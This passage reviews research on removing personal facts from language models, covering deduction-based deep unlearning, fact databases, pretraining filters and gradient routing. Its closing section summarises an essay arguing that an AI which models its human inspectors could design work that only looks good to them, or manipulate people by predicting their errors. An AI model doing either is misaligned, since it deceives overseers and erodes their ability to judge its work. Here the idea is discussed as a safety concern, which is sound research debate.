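Wu and colleagues found it hard to test this on real facts because public knowledge graphs have gaps. Some record that one country borders another but not the reverse. So they built an artificial dataset, EDU-RELAT, with 100 fictitious people from four generations, 400 facts about their family relationships, 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing family relationships. They trained GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Removing a single fact so that it could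 not be deduced from the others could require removing more than ten facts.

Two of the methods were gradient ascent and NPO. The third, task vectors, trains a copy of the model heavily on the target fact and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The fourth, Who's Harry Potter, trains a similar copy and lowers the probability of the words that copy favours. The table gives the average accuracy that remained once recall had reached 0.8.

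| Model | Gradient ascent (%) | NPO (%) | Task vectors (%) | Who's Harry Potter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Even the best result, 77%, means the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts, about 160, in the attempt to remove one. The attempt also usually failed, because the target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8. The measured recall may be slightly too low, because finding the best minimal set is computationally hard and the researchers compared only a sample. When they kept accuracy at 80% or more, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3. Superficial unlearning was much easier, and gradient ascent achieved it with little loss of other facts.

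With gradient ascent, both Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the family facts being closer to the facts targeted for removal, which were also about family. The wording of the questions may also matter, as in the Enron experiment. The family questions all take the form "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?", and the answer is always one of eleven words, such as "Child". Training on a retain set might have reduced the losses, but none of the four methods did this.

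### Rules with exceptions

How many facts deep unlearning has to remove depends on the deduction rules. The rule about Camila's husband treats every stepson as a son, so its conclusion is false if Wyatt was born in Xavier's earlier marriage. Taken literally, two of the ten rules for "child" in the EDU-RELAT paper also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. Rules like these add ways to deduce a fact, so a method has to remove more facts to block them all.

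Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, weigh the evidence in what a model still knows to judge whether a removed fact can be inferred, instead of applying fixed rules. In their example, a model has forgotten who runs a company but still associates someone with overseeing its operations, attending board meetings and signing executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely.

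Wei and colleagues test for such clues by asking the unlearned model about facts from a public knowledge graph that might connect the target's subject to its object. The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and they keep the facts it accepts with enough confidence. A stronger language model then judges how well those facts support the target, and the researchers check its judgements against people's. They count unlearning as successful if the support is below a chosen threshold.

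By this standard, the usual tests overstated how much the models had forgotten, and even related facts that a model held with low confidence could undo the unlearning. The result depends on how well the judge reasons, so a better judge might find that a fact now considered forgotten can still be worked out.

### Cutting the paths to a fact

Deep unlearning would be more practical if a method could find the supporting facts itself and remove only a few of them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, DUMIC, which works on top of ordinary unlearning methods.

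DUMIC looks for ways to deduce a fact, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. It first prompts the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in the output, such as those of his parents. It adds names that are missing from the output but that a decoding tool, the Jacobian lens, finds in the model's intermediate vectors. It then prompts the model for whether and how each name relates to Ron, and repeats the process from the new names until it reaches Ginny or a maximum number of steps. Another language model discards paths whose facts don't together support the conclusion that Ron and Ginny are siblings. DUMIC also drops facts for which the model's confidence is low.

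The last stage chooses a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every remaining path. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that Molly is Ron's mother, 0.8 that Arthur is Ginny's father, and 0.95 that Molly is Ginny's mother. One path from Ron to Ginny runs through each parent, and removing the weaker link in each gives a total of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. But if the model is also 0.9 confident that Arthur and Molly are married, a path remains from Ron to Arthur to Molly to Ginny. The minimum cut is then to remove both of Ron's parents, for a total of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Ron also has five brothers, and each one the model knows about adds another path.

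Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, both released in 2026 and much larger than the models in the EDU-RELAT tests. Their targets were the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in a graph of the Harry Potter novels. They compared three forget sets. The smallest contained only the targets, DUMIC's contained 236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma, and the largest added every supporting fact found, for a total of 616 facts for Qwen and 639 for Gemma.

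A path scores 1 in the test if the model gets any fact on it wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The other score in the table is the share of nearby facts (those within three steps of the target but not on a supporting path) for which the model's answer stayed the same. "NPO + retain" also trains the model on facts to keep.

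| Method | Facts removed | Qwen, paths broken | Qwen, nearby facts kept | Gemma, paths broken | Gemma, nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent | DUMIC's cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | All supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO + retain | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
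| NPO + retain | DUMIC's cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| NPO + retain | All supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With the cut, both methods broke more paths than when they removed only the targets, and did far less harm than when they removed every supporting fact. On Gemma, removing every supporting fact by gradient ascent reduced the scores for nearby facts and on a reasoning test to zero. Its MMLU score fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%.

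Some of the improvement came from training on more facts. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, gradient ascent's path score rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Choosing the supporting facts by minimum cut raised it only to 0.93. With all five unlearning methods they tried, the model also kept fewer nearby facts when they used the minimum cut than when they used the expanded set. Choosing the facts made a bigger difference for NPO with a retain set, where it raised the path score from 0.72 to 0.88.

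DUMIC can only cut the paths it finds. On Gemma it kept 1,376 supporting paths, while a search of the reference graph found 2,794. When the researchers increased the number of targets from 50 to 200, the average path score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Removing one fact about a character is therefore much easier than removing many facts about real people, whose connections are not fully listed in any novel.

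### Making the model do the deduction

Other tests ask the unlearned model questions it can answer only by using the removed fact indirectly. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained models to forget facts from Wikidata using only direct questions. They then reworded the questions, reversed them, and built them into questions that take two or three steps to answer. The score is one minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so 1 means that none of the correct answer appeared.

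On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the unlearning method NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions, 0.41 on multi-step questions and 0.21 on reversed ones. Before unlearning, the scores were between 0.07 and 0.11. The weak result on reversed questions fits the reversal curse, in which a model learns the two directions of a fact separately. The paper's own method, NEDS, combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten neighbouring facts. It scored 1.00 on direct and multi-step questions, but 0.73 on reversed ones.

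Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of reasoning, including chains of facts and elimination, where the answer is found by ruling out the alternatives. Unlearning with NPO reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 59% on direct questions, 66% on chains and only 16% on elimination questions. On all three models, elimination was also one of the two kinds of question on which gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors reduced accuracy least. This may be partly because listing the alternatives makes the answer easier to guess.

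A good score on tests like these doesn't prove deep unlearning, because someone could still ask about each step separately, as ThinkEval does after edits.

Leaks may also depend on how richly connected a fact is. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using questions about Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They use "entanglement" to mean connections between names that occur together in text, not overlap in a model's internal encoding. A question scores higher for entanglement if it mentions names that are close to the best-known figures in the network these connections form.

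Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights answered the higher-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations between score and accuracy of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with the Who's Harry Potter method, these correlations weakened but stayed positive. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, they became negative, from −0.14 to −0.25. Richly connected facts were therefore more likely than other facts to survive the Who's Harry Potter method, but less likely to survive gradient ascent.

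Shah and colleagues also reworded questions to raise their scores, usually by replacing a pronoun or a general description with a specific name. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after unlearning with the Who's Harry Potter method and fell from 13% to 4% after unlearning with gradient ascent. They conclude that the connections cause the difference, but a more specific name may also give the model a hint.

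They suggest that facts about public figures are harder to remove than facts about private individuals, because more text connects the facts about public figures. Their results with gradient ascent point the other way, and they tested no private individuals. Still, a fact about a famous person is probably easier to deduce, because the training data is likely to contain more of the facts that imply it.

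### Facts that no method could remove alone

Suppose Camila Flores asks a company to remove the fact that Wyatt is her child, but the model can still name her husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can work out the third, assuming a father's wife is his child's mother. This is true whether the weights store the three facts together or far apart.

The company could remove the marriage, which is also a fact about Xavier. It could remove the fact of who Wyatt's father is, which concerns two people who haven't asked for anything to be removed. Or it could try to remove the general rule about families, but the model would then be worse at reasoning about everyone's relatives, and a person reading its answers would know the rule anyway. Training the model to refuse the question would hide its answer, but the fact could still be deduced.

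So some single facts about a person cannot, even in principle, be separated from other facts that the model is supposed to keep. This happens when the remaining facts imply the target, as family facts often do. When they only make it likely, as in the chief executive example, removal can at best reduce the model to an informed guess. If the model knew that Camila married Xavier long after Wyatt was born, the marriage would reveal much less.

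Whether a deduction counts as a failure also depends on the purpose of the removal. A model trained from scratch without any text that names Camila's child could still work out who the child is from facts about her marriage and the child's father. That meets the standard if the aim is to undo the effect of particular training data, but not if Camila wants to keep anyone from learning the fact through the model.

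Removing everything about a person is logically simpler than removing one fact. In the ten rules for "child" in EDU-RELAT, every name in the conclusion must already appear in one of the premises. If the model loses every fact that mentions Camila, rules of this kind can't produce a new one about her. The model could then no longer name Xavier's wife or Wyatt's mother, though it could still infer that Wyatt has a mother, as everyone does. It could keep facts that don't mention Camila. Deduction therefore can't explain why models that unlearned celebrities also lost so many facts about related people.

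The limit also doesn't apply to arbitrary details. No general rule leads from Camila's family, job and home town to her phone number. In the United States, her home town may suggest the area code, but that still leaves almost eight million possible numbers. Unless the model also knows the number as her husband's or her employer's, it can be removed without affecting anything else. Max Schrems's birthday is similar, since his age narrows down the year but not the day. An email address at a large company, like those in the Enron experiment, is easier to work out, because it often consists of the person's name and the company's domain.

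Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that NEDS may work less well on isolated private facts, because it needs neighbouring facts to train on. They expect most people who ask for deletion to have enough connected facts, such as an employer or a location. Those connected facts may help a method protect what should stay, but someone could also use them to deduce what was removed.

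## Can a model be trained without knowledge of particular people and still know the world?

A model can probably be trained without knowledge of a limited number of named people and still have general knowledge of the world. In several experiments, researchers kept a set of facts or a whole subject out of a model's weights from the start of training, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on tests of other knowledge. But these models were small by current standards, and none of the experiments filtered real people out of ordinary text. People are harder to leave out than a subject like medicine, because they turn up in almost every kind of writing.

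Leaving knowledge out of training is a different test from removing it afterward, because it doesn't risk damaging the rest of the model. Researchers can train two models the same way, but leave certain text out of one model's training data, and then compare them. TOFU and the Enron experiment do this to get a baseline for unlearning.

A lower score may still reflect the loss of general knowledge that was in the removed text. The comparison also shows only whether a model can learn the rest without knowledge of people, not whether ordinary training keeps the two separate.

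### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a city of work determined by the employer. The researchers then trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where a correct answer showed that the model could extract a fact from a biography it was trained on.

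When each person had one biography, always with the sentences in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A much larger model, with 682 million weights, did no better. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's facts from the model's internal vectors. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify nearly all the facts as soon as it had read the name. When it had trained on a single biography of each person, they could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text gave it. The model had apparently learned to link the employer to a particular birthday and university instead of to the name. How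 tightly a model ties one person's facts together therefore depends partly on how varied the text about that person is. Editing methods such as ROME, which act at the name, rely on the model having linked the facts to the name.

In the same experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether knowledge of some people helps a model answer questions about others. They added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. People in the original group, called the minority, still had one biography each. They then trained the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the minority. The table gives the share of these that it answered correctly.

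| Biographies | Without celebrities (%) | With celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written from sentence templates | 4.4 | 86.8 |
| Written by a language model | 10.0 | 76.3 |

The text about the minority was the same in both columns. Training on text about the celebrities taught the model to attach facts to names, and it then did so for everyone. When the researchers replaced the celebrity text with 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, the model's English improved, but it still did poorly on questions about the minority. Wikipedia contains many biographies, so the benefit seems to require text similar in form to the text about the minority.

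This suggests that leaving well-documented people out of training could make a model worse at answering questions about everyone else. Someone who wants a model to know few people might not mind that loss. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a model would lose its general knowledge, which these experiments barely tested.

The invented people also differ from real ones in that none of them are related, and almost none of their facts follows from another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, treats this as an advantage because it lets researchers study recall separately from reasoning. But the data can't show what a model fails to learn about a sister when her brother is left out. The models were also trained on the biographies hundreds of times, whereas an ordinary model may be trained on a page about an obscure person only once or twice.

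A second paper in the series tested how well models combine facts about people with general rules. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. The model could already name nearly everyone's major. After training on questions about 50,000 people, it got 53.9% right, barely above chance, when it had to answer immediately, and 99.6% right when it first wrote down the two majors. As the reversal curse would predict, the model scored close to zero when given all of a person's other facts and asked for their first name, unless the biographies had put some facts before the name.

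The result for majors suggests that a model applies a general rule to a fact about a person much more easily once the fact is written out in its text. If so, the fact may not need to be in the weights, as long as the model can look it up when needed.

### Keeping the facts in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models that work this way, called LMLMs, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (also listed with "Limited Memory" in place of "Large Memory"). Their example is a sentence that gives the date and place of Napoleon's birth and names his mother, Letizia Bonaparte. The fact that everyone is born to a mother at some place and time is common knowledge and belongs in the weights. The date, the place and her name are specific to Napoleon and go into a database.

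The researchers prepared the training text in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents, each as a fact triple such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15th, 1769).
2. A smaller model learned to filter out bad annotations, such as facts that the context did not support.
3. Another small model, trained on the cleaned examples, annotated a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. This gave a database of 54.6 million triples.

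In the annotated text, a database query stands just before each fact, followed by the value that the database returns. During training, the model learns to write the query but gets no reward for predicting the value. In symbols, if m is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and 1 for all others, the loss is roughly

L = −(1/Σₜ mₜ) Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model therefore gains little from memorising Napoleon's birthday. When it later writes about him, it produces the query, the program looks up the closest match and adds the value to the text, and the model continues from there.

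Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights and compared each with an ordinary model of the same design trained on the same text. Both kinds did about equally well on five general tests of language understanding. The table compares the largest pair on two tests of facts, with a much bigger ordinary model for reference. For FactScore, the model writes biographies, and its score is the share of their claims that a trusted source supports. For T-REx, the model completes short factual statements.

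| Model | FactScore (%) | T-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same LMLM without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With the database, a small model wrote biographies nearly as accurate as those of a model about 18 times its size. Moving facts out of the weights did not harm its language ability, at least on these tests. The model also learned to look facts up more easily than it learned to remember them.

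The third row is less encouraging. Without its database, the LMLM wrote biographies nearly as accurate as the ordinary model's and completed about three quarters as many statements. Some of this could be guesswork, since a name often suggests a nationality and many true claims in a biography are vague. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights. Further training would be a harder test of how much stays, since it brought back so many of the Enron details.

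To test deletion, the researchers deleted the database entries for ten of TOFU's invented authors. The model was then statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned about those authors, and its scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts did not fall. This took no further training and no retain set. NPO, the best of the training-based methods in the comparison, reduced the model's general scores.

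This is the cleanest removal of a person described so far, but it covers only invented authors. For this test the researchers started from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way, and put only those authors in the database. Whatever Llama had learned about real people was still in its weights, so deleting an entry for Napoleon's birthday from the database would not have made this model forget it.

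Even in a model trained as an LMLM from the start, someone has to decide which entries to delete. Removing every entry that begins with Napoleon leaves the ones in which he is the value, such as the entry that names Letizia Bonaparte's son. Camila Flores's child would still follow from the entries for her husband and the boy's father. The lookup also accepts a close match when there is no exact one, so a query about a deleted person might return the birthday of someone with a similar name. Zhao and colleagues list errors from inexact matching among the method's limitations, but say such errors are easy to trace.

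### Leaving out a whole subject

Other researchers remove text before training, so that the model has no source for the unwanted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, which made the experiment much larger than those with databases or invented people.

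Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, about 8.4% of the main training text. For the final phase of training, another version added a classifier that checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so any lower performance wasn't caused by training on fewer tokens.

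The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject, training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models still learned it far less readily than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text quickly restored the suppressed knowledge, but it had no such effect on the filtered models, which had no knowledge of the subject to restore.

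However, the filtered models did well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, even though they had no stored knowledge of the subject. A model that had never learned about Prince could presumably do the same with an article about him. This makes filtering less harmful to usefulness but also less protective of privacy, because a model that can search the web needs no stored knowledge of a person to answer questions about them.

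Dropping whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medicine out of models while preserving biology, and compared two methods. In the first, the model receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, much as an LMLM treats the values from its database. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical token. The first method keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn some medicine from them.

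With models of 521 million weights, removing tokens did less harm to biology than removing documents, for the same loss of medicine. The researchers then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect in terms of computing. If a filtered model trained with computing C does as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with C′, then

slowdown = C / C′

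For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold from removing documents and more than 7,000-fold from replacing tokens. The second figure is probably rough, because the trained models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, and a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to correspond to a model smaller than any of them. The trend is clearer, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

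The 1.8-billion-weight models trained on filtered text scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores on biology, other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall. Biology is this experiment's closest equivalent to the neighbour facts in RWKU, where unlearning a celebrity also lowered scores on questions about related people. The two experiments removed different kinds of knowledge and used different tests, but the contrast suggests that some of the damage in RWKU came from the unlearning and not from any necessary link between a target and its neighbours.

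*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes to train on all the text and control where in the network the model learns each part of it. In ordinary training, a signal sent backwards from the network's output determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask at chosen points, usually 1 to let it through and 0 to stop it. The mask depends on the text, so a designer could let medical text change only one group of weights. The mask affects what the model learns from that step, but not its predictions during it. If training follows the masks closely, deleting that group afterwards should remove the model's medical knowledge without anyone having to find where it is stored.

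A filter has to recognise nearly all the unwanted text, but routing may not. Rathi and Radford explain that a model could in principle learn from a few labelled examples which text belongs in the reserved weights, then put unlabelled examples there too. If that works for people, passing mentions that nobody had labelled might also end up in those weights. But a designer couldn't reserve weights for each of millions of people. A single group of weights for everyone would be easier, and deleting it would remove the model's knowledge of all of them at once.

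### Why people are harder to leave out than medicine

Only a minority of documents are about medicine, but people appear in news, history, fiction, recipes and software documentation. A filter that dropped every document naming a person would remove a large part of the training text, including much of its information about other subjects.

Leaving out one person is much easier, since a filter could search for the name. But a simple search for "Prince" would also catch the Prince of Wales, and text about the singer often calls him something else. A company that has already trained its model would also have to retrain it for every new removal request, whereas deleting a database entry takes no training.

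Filters also miss some passages, and the consequences depend on how famous the person is. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the passages that mention someone and misses the rest at random. A star with 100,000 mentions would still appear in about 1,000 passages, while someone with ten mentions would have all of them removed about 90% of the time. Even a small remainder can matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from training documents that were in English, with only occasional French phrases.

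The results with invented biographies suggest that a single leftover page might be enough to teach a model something it can use. The model could answer most questions about people who had one biography when its training data also included celebrities, but few when it didn't. Ordinary training text covers plenty of celebrities. However, the model had seen each of those single biographies many times, so a page that appears once would probably teach it less.

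Every language model lacks information about some people because its training text ends on a certain date. A model whose text ends in 2022 can't name anyone who first became known in 2024, and nobody expects this to make it worse at chemistry. This is only weak evidence that knowledge of people is separable from general knowledge, because the cut-off leaves out a small share of people and removes other recent information too. An earlier date would leave out more people but also more of the world. For example, training only on text from before 1900 would leave out antibiotics along with all living celebrities.

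Anonymised text would be a better test. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with every personal name replaced by a placeholder. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that models can learn well from text with many gaps, but choosing the placeholders would be difficult. If everyone had the same one, stories about two people would be hard to follow, and the model might learn less about how families or governments work. If each person kept their own placeholder throughout the text, the model could learn Prince's whole biography under another label, and anyone who recognised the songs could identify him.

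Removing a person's name also leaves descriptions of them. "The singer of 'Purple Rain' was born in Minneapolis" states a fact about Prince without naming him. Some names are also part of general knowledge. A model needs the word "Parkinson's" to talk about the disease, even if it knows nothing about James Parkinson. Much of history consists of what particular people did, so a model trained without information about them would score worse on a history test, however well its knowledge was organised. Whether a lower score means the model doesn't know the world depends on what the test is meant to measure.

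Finally, a model that doesn't know someone may still answer questions about them. In Rathi and Radford's tests, models trained without medical tokens still gave medical-sounding answers to health questions, but they were correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary model. A model could similarly invent a biography for a person it doesn't know, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained that ChatGPT had done to him. Leaving a person out of the training data therefore protects their true details but not their reputation, unless the model also learns to admit that it doesn't know. That may be feasible, since Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than ordinary models did.

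### Not knowing people and not knowing how people think

*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and DeepMind, proposes putting more effort into designs that work without human models. One example of a human model is a program that predicts which outcomes people would approve of.

One of their reasons is that people learn more from inspecting an AI's work when the AI knows less about how they will judge it. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, and people who inspect the design before using it. If the AI knows a lot about what people approve of, its design may look good because the AI has learned what looks good to inspectors. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good is more likely to be good.

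Another reason is that mistakes could be worse. A system that understood human psychology accurately could manipulate people more easily, because it could predict their errors and what they overlook. A programming error that reversed the system's goal would also be more dangerous if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles. The essay raises two further concerns. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that models humans might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although the essay describes the added risk of the second as small.

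Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard these arguments as decisive. They accept that a system without human models may be hard to put to use, because people's wishes are the most direct guide to what a useful system should do. A system may also learn about the people who supervise its reasoning, so a design that strictly avoids human models would have to give up some supervision.

Leaving named people out of training would do little about most of these concerns. A system doesn't need to know anyone's name to learn that people trust confident answers or skip the end of a long document. Zhao and colleagues' method removes specific facts but deliberately keeps common knowledge in the weights, and common knowledge includes how people usually behave. Such a system could read a file about someone and immediately apply its general understanding of people to them. A list of names and addresses would be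 a serious privacy risk, but it wouldn't explain how anyone thinks.

The two kinds of ignorance overlap when a model knows one person very well. A model that had read everything an engineer wrote online might be able to predict what would persuade that engineer. If the engineer supervised the model, leaving those writings out of its training could slightly reduce the risk of manipulation, even if the model still understood people in general.

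Filtering training data seems a poor way to make a model ignorant of human thinking. Rathi and Radford could filter out medicine because a classifier could identify medical words. Words that reveal how people think can't be separated in the same way, because nearly all text reflects what its writer believed or wanted, and a language model learns to predict what people write. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But they note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them.
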